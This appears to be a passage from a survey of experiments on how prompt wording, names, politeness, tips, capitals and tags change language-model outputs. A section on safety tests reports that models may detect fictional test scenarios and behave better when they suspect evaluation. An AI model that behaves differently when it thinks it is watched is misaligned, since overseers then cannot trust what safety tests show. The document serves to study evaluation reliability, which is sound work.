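In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz tested two of the sensitive names and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers each, and found no noticeable difference. The researcher also found none with simpler yes-or-no grading, or on 282 tasks from an existing security benchmark that uses a program instead of a model to look for flaws.

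This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. If the true rates were 19% and 27%, an experiment with 100 answers per condition would find a significant difference about 28% of the time, and one with 282 answers about 64% of the time. The first attempt also had a baseline of 85% vulnerable code, so its tasks or its grading must have differed a lot from CrowdStrike's. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the approach may have caused the failure and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

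Less sensitive names seem to have little effect on the security of generated code. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) replaced general terms in nine coding tasks with terms from eight industries, so that "database" became "patient DB" for a hospital. Across six models, including DeepSeek-R1, standard security scanners flagged 14.0% of the code with the general terms and 13.2% with the industry terms. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly −5.5 to +3.9 points, so the industry terms could still have raised the rate by almost four points, slightly less than the 4.4 points for Tibet. All the flagged code came from three of the nine tasks.

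### Personal names

Employers, banks and hospitals could use models to assess people, so many researchers have tested whether a name that suggests a gender or ethnicity changes the result. In the simplest test, a model scores the same application twice, once with the name "Emily" and once with "Lakisha". If the scores differ, the reason may be race, but the names may also suggest different ages or social classes, and one may be more common in the training text.

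Suppose that the average score for name $j$ in group $g$ is $\mu_g + u_j$, where $u_j$ is the part peculiar to that name and has variance $\sigma^2$. With $k$ names per group, the choice of names adds a variance of

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}$$

to the measured difference between two groups. If $\sigma$ is 0.10 on a five-point scale, two single names will typically differ by about 0.14 points even if the model treats the groups identically. With ten names per group, the figure falls to 0.045. Running the same two names on a million applications doesn't reduce it at all.

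In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used 40 names, five for each combination of gender and group (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). They attached every name to each of 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) rated the cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in a total of 40,726 requests.

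None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The nearest to an effect was in ratings, where Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). The corresponding gap in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 percentage points (interval −0.5 to +0.2). A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much as any name, and candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking.

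They also reworded the instructions for a subset of the applications. Among the applications in that subset that both Black and White names shared, the gap between the two groups was 0.01 points. Across the whole subset, Black names scored 0.32 points lower, but that gap was misleading because the Black and White names were not all on the same applications.

Larger samples reveal small gaps in some models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications, with names drawn from lists of distinctively Black and White names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with White names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues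 describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of one model. Their confidence intervals account for several pairs sharing a job posting, but not for the choice of names.

Even a well-designed test of names doesn't measure how a model treats a group in general. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names from three lists with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit descriptions of the user. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the comparison covered 14.8 million prompts. Signals of the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses, and the direction of the apparent bias could depend on the signal, according to that summary.

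An explicit label can have more influence than the characteristic it names. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compares prompts that call somebody a dialect speaker with prompts that contain text in the dialect. When models had to associate the speakers with character traits, the two methods gave significantly different results in 44 of 60 comparisons. The label produced the stronger bias in 70% of those 44.

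### Names that give away a test

A swap test can fail because the model recognises it. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under names from four ethnic groups, the models returned a tie every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But the results were the same when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the models probably recognised the test from the identical text rather than the ethnic names.

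Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications that varied in quality but were equally good overall for each group. With these applications, models describing the requests in their own words called only 2% of them fairness tests. When the researchers instead offered a list of possible purposes, the models picked a fairness test for 70% of the requests. They also picked it for 74% of similar requests with no ethnic contrast, so the question had evidently suggested the answer.

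The same problem affects safety tests, which often place a model in a fictional company and give it a chance to misbehave. A placeholder such as "Acme Corp" or an address at example.com might reveal that the company is fictional, and a model that notices may behave better. Anthropic reports that the system prompts, tools and codebases its automated auditor creates often contain such giveaways. It adds that a model's answer about whether a transcript looks realistic is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how well models can judge this.

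*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an attempt to find out which features of one set of safety scenarios make models suspect a test, and to rewrite the scenarios to be more realistic. This proved difficult. Rewriting a scenario changes much more than a name, and no published experiment seems to have replaced only the placeholder company or domain name. Such an experiment should use several invented but plausible names, because a real company's reputation could also affect the model's behaviour. It should measure what the model does as well as whether it mentions a test.

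Rewording a safety test can change its result even if the model does not detect that it is being tested, but the changes are hard to separate from noise. In a five-day project in 2026, participants in an AI safety training course used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of each prompt in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The variations ranged from typing errors to changes of tone, and the participants tried them on 14 models. Most of the results were inconsistent. They did not support the researchers' expectations that larger models would be more stable and that deeper changes would have larger effects.

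One exception was that presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, mostly the less capable ones. Sycophancy scores also varied more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same prompt, so wording probably had some effect even where the effect had no consistent direction.

The project was too small to establish much more than that, with only seven original prompts and four answers to each variation. A model that lies half the time would by chance give four lies or four honest answers one time in eight, which would look like a complete change in behaviour. An experiment on company names would need many more scenarios and answers, especially if the name has only a small effect.

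## Popular rules about prompt wording

People who write prompts share rules about wording, such as putting the important instruction in capitals, saying please, offering a tip or using the right tags. Few of these rules come with experimental evidence. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) examines the files in which developers leave standing instructions for coding agents, and finds that practitioners' advice about them is largely untested in controlled comparisons. Some of the popular rules have been tested enough to judge, though often only on older models.

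### Capitals and the word CRITICAL

One popular rule is that a model follows an instruction more reliably if it contains capitals or words such as CRITICAL and MUST. No published experiment seems to have changed only those features. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write JSON that matched a schema. With a plain prompt, 64.9% of attempts failed, mostly because the model put code fences (lines of backticks) around the JSON. With a prompt that began "CRITICAL: You MUST", 52.4% failed.

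But the emphatic prompt also specified which backticks to leave out, required a curly bracket as the first character, and included a warning that any other output would be rejected. Another prompt, which omitted the word CRITICAL and included one correct and one incorrect example, had a failure rate of 50.0%. Verma ran the new prompts after the plain one, on a different mix of questions, and draws no conclusion about which works best.

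Capitals can influence a model in other ways. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) took questions whose answers appeared in the prompt and put those answers in capitals. In seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this drew attention to the answer and raised accuracy by up to 8.95 points. On multiple-choice questions, however, capitals on the right option are a hint that a person would also take. The changes in two small reasoning models were typically below half a point. Alternating capitals (lIkE tHiS) drew even more attention but lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. These results don't show that capitals make a model obey an instruction.

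Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now recommends softer language for some models. It warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may call a tool too often if the prompt still contains emphatic wording written for less responsive models. The guide gives no figures, so the case against capitals is also untested. There is no good evidence for adding them either.

### "Never" and "avoid"

Anthropic also advises developers to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do, and to give reasons. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas on coding agents. The study ended a project's instruction file with an added line requiring a marker comment in every Python function the agent wrote or changed. It tested four wordings of the line, running each three times on 86 tasks. The table shows how often the agents complied fully.

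| Model | "Add the comment …" | The same, with a reason | "If you add or modify …" | "Never add or modify … without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The "never" version did significantly worse than the direct one for Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, but not for Claude Opus 5. Giving a reason made no difference for Claude Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and raised it by 14 for gpt-oss-120b. The 54-point gap between the best and worst wording for Claude Sonnet 5 is far too large to be noise. But Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each kind, and "never add a function without the comment" is a roundabout way to ask for a comment.

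The rest of the sentence can matter as much as the negative word. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested instructions that set an exact count. One sentence with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points compared with a positive instruction, but another sentence with "avoid" had almost no effect. In a follow-up on nine models, moving the target towards the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance by 18.2 points. So a short, direct request is a sensible default, but the evidence doesn't show that the words "never" or "avoid" themselves lower compliance.

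### Greetings and politeness

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) was an early test of small changes to prompts, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 11 classification tasks. Cohen reports in *To "Howdy," or Not to "Howdy," That Is the Question* that adding a single space at the start or end of a prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 answers, and that greetings or a final "Thank you" had similar effects. Specifying an output format changed at least 10% of answers. No variation improved accuracy on every task. Some of the changes may have been ordinary variation between runs, since 500 in 11,000 is less than 5%, which is about the highest rate of change that Faghih and colleagues found when they reran a prompt.

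*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, is a better test of politeness. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". They then counted how many questions each model answered correctly in at least 51, at least 90 and all 100 attempts. These three thresholds and two models give six comparisons between the two wordings.

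Only one of these was significant. At the lowest threshold, GPT-4o mini passed 6.6 percentage points fewer questions with the order than with "please". GPT-4o passed 4.0 points more with the order (p = 0.065). Removing the instruction about the answer's format had a clearer effect. The share of questions that the models always got right fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini.

The two wordings sometimes produced very different results on individual questions. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and another question 63 points more often with the other. Differences this large over 100 attempts are not sampling noise, even allowing for the 198 questions tested. But they largely cancelled out in the average, and nobody could have predicted which questions would benefit. Politeness may not have caused them, because the experiment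 had no neutral paraphrases to show how much any other rewording changes the answers.

A popular claim from the same year is that rude prompts work better. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o scored 80.8% with the most polite version and 84.8% with the rudest. That gap amounts to two questions, which is weak evidence about other questions even if repeated runs made it precise for those 50. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) tested five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and found that the effect of tone depended on both the model and the language. Llama 3 was the most sensitive, with a range of 11.5%.

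Politeness therefore changes some answers but has no reliable effect on accuracy, at least in these models, which all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Tips and threats

The advice to offer a model money began with a social media post. Salinas and Morstatter tested it by adding sentences such as "I'm going to tip $1000 for a perfect response!" to their prompts. Accuracy hardly changed, whether the prompt offered $1, offered $1,000 or said there would be no tip.

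Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested the same idea on 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudokus and counting the zeros in a table. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer, 68.1% when it ruled out payment and 68.5% when it didn't mention money. Each figure is based on 3,680 answers ($23 \times 8 \times 20$), so an average effect of more than two or three points is unlikely. Half of the tasks were so easy that the models had little room to improve, but they showed no consistent gain on the harder ones either.

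Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model always makes its maximum effort. That claim goes further than their data, since the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought can vary with the prompt. Promising a tip is still not a useful way to improve accuracy.

The evidence that threatening a model improves its output is weak. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better performance under some threats, but describes this as a correlation and lists other possible causes, such as the prompts being more complex. Milder forms of pressure don't seem to help much with programming. Deaconu et al. (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, added persuasion techniques from organisational psychology to coding prompts and found that the effects were too small to improve code reliably. The choice of model and the difficulty of the task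 mattered more.

### Tag names and section titles

Developers often mark the parts of a prompt with titles or with tags such as `<context>` and `<instructions>`. Some advice implies that particular names work better than others, such as `<context>` rather than `<background>`. No published experiment seems to have changed only the name of a tag or the title of a section, so there is no effect size to report.

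In 2025, Anthropic told developers that Claude had not been trained on any canonical "best" tags and recommended names that fit the content. Its current guide asks for consistent, descriptive names. This advice is reasonable for the same reason that clear field names are useful in a schema.

Researchers have tested whether prompts should use markup. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025) found that XML, which puts tags in angle brackets, worked well with Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo but less well with Llama 3 and Mistral. Markdown improved results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral but worsened them for GPT-4o mini and Phi-3. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026), a system that drafts contract bids received the same notes as prose or as nested XML. It answered the client's question properly in 23 of 31 cases with prose and 15 of 31 with XML. If the two sets of cases were independent,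 chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The XML version had a `<requester>` tag near the top, which may have drawn the model's attention to the client instead of the answer.

### How a rule gets started

People who rewrite a prompt usually change several things at once and then credit the most memorable change. Verma's emphatic prompt could have become an anecdote about the word CRITICAL, but it also added four instructions about format. The story that renaming an answer field raised accuracy from 4.5% to 95% became popular in the same way.

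A rule can also start from a real observation. Someone who adds "please" to a question may see a large improvement every time they try it, as happened with GPT-4o on some of the Wharton questions, and wrongly expect the same on other questions. Headlines can strengthen this expectation. Cohen's article on the Southern California study has the subheading "Does saying 'howdy!' affect accuracy? Yes!", but Cohen goes on to report that no variation suited all the tasks.

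People can keep following a popular rule after the model it came from has been replaced. Strong language may well have helped with models that called tools too rarely, but Anthropic now warns that it can make later models call them too often. Anthropic's guide has separate pages for different models, and the company tells readers to re-check any technique measured on another model.

The largest source of false rules is probably luck. Suppose that somebody tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and that all 20 are equally good, with a 70% chance of a right answer on each question. The standard deviation of a score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or 4.6 points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the expected score of the luckiest prompt is about

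$$0.70 + 1.87\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.786.$$

The winner appears to be more than eight points better than the average prompt, but its expected score on 100 new questions is 70%, the same as the others. The apparent advantage is smaller if the model answers many questions consistently. If it always gets 50 of the questions right and 10 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40, the luckiest prompt still beats the average by about six points. Whoever finds that prompt will look for an explanation in its wording, and could credit any unusual phrase.

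### Searching for irrelevant prompts

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) deliberately carried out such a search, but tested the winning prompts on new questions. They wanted to know whether instructions unrelated to a task can improve a model's answers. They used Qwen3.5-27B to write 24 candidate prompts for each benchmark. They told it to avoid the subject of the questions and any advice on how to solve them, and to draw on odd material such as keepers of lamps, sealed chambers and silent rites. A filter rejected candidates that contained forbidden words, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics.

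The researchers scored the candidates on training questions, kept the best five and had the generator write 24 variations on them. After three rounds, they picked the final prompt on a separate validation set and measured its accuracy on test questions not used in the search. The comparison included seven standard prompts, such as a request to think step by step, and PromptWizard, a program that optimises relevant prompts for each benchmark. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge and story-based reasoning.

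| Model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The two larger models gained 8 and 13 points over the best standard prompt, and the two smallest gained nothing. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 18 points, for Qwen3.5-27B on MMLU-Pro. The scores are on unseen questions, so a lucky selection can't explain the gains.

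The gains mostly didn't carry over to other models or benchmarks. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on GSM8K's arithmetic questions with prompts the search had found for it on that benchmark, but 14.2% with those from the medical benchmark. Much of that drop is probably because prompts for multiple-choice questions ask for a letter, while the arithmetic questions need a number. A single prompt chosen for all seven benchmarks worked as well for Qwen3.5-27B (73.3%) as the seven separate ones, but did 4 points worse for OLMo-3-7B.

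The lamps and rites probably did not cause the gains. Every prompt also told the model to answer the question directly and to put the answer on a final line in a fixed format. When the researchers replaced most of the text with gibberish but kept those instructions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA, compared with 54.4% for the readable prompts and 41.1% for the best standard one. The standard prompts may also have been a poor baseline. With them, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 47 to 83% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, where the much smaller OLMo-3-7B reached 89% with PromptWizard. The larger model may have run out of space or written answers that the scorer couldn't parse, so part of its gain could be a scoring artefact.

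One result suggests the opposite. On a set of murder mysteries, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored near chance with the format rule alone and best with the complete prompt, which included a role and tone. But this model gained nothing over the standard prompts on average, and asking it to think step by step worked just as well on the mysteries.

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that steer a model towards a particular kind of answer. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when told to do so directly. But the instructions to the prompt generator suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path", so those prompts were relevant to the task. Steering failed when the target was a prime number, which was harder to hint at indirectly. The model gave a prime number on 15.4% of arithmetic questions with the indirect prompts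 and on 65.7% with a plain command.

The experiment does not compare its prompt with the bare question or with a plain sentence asking for a direct answer on the last line. If that sentence worked as well as the wording about keepers of lamps, the finding would be about clear formatting rather than irrelevant words.
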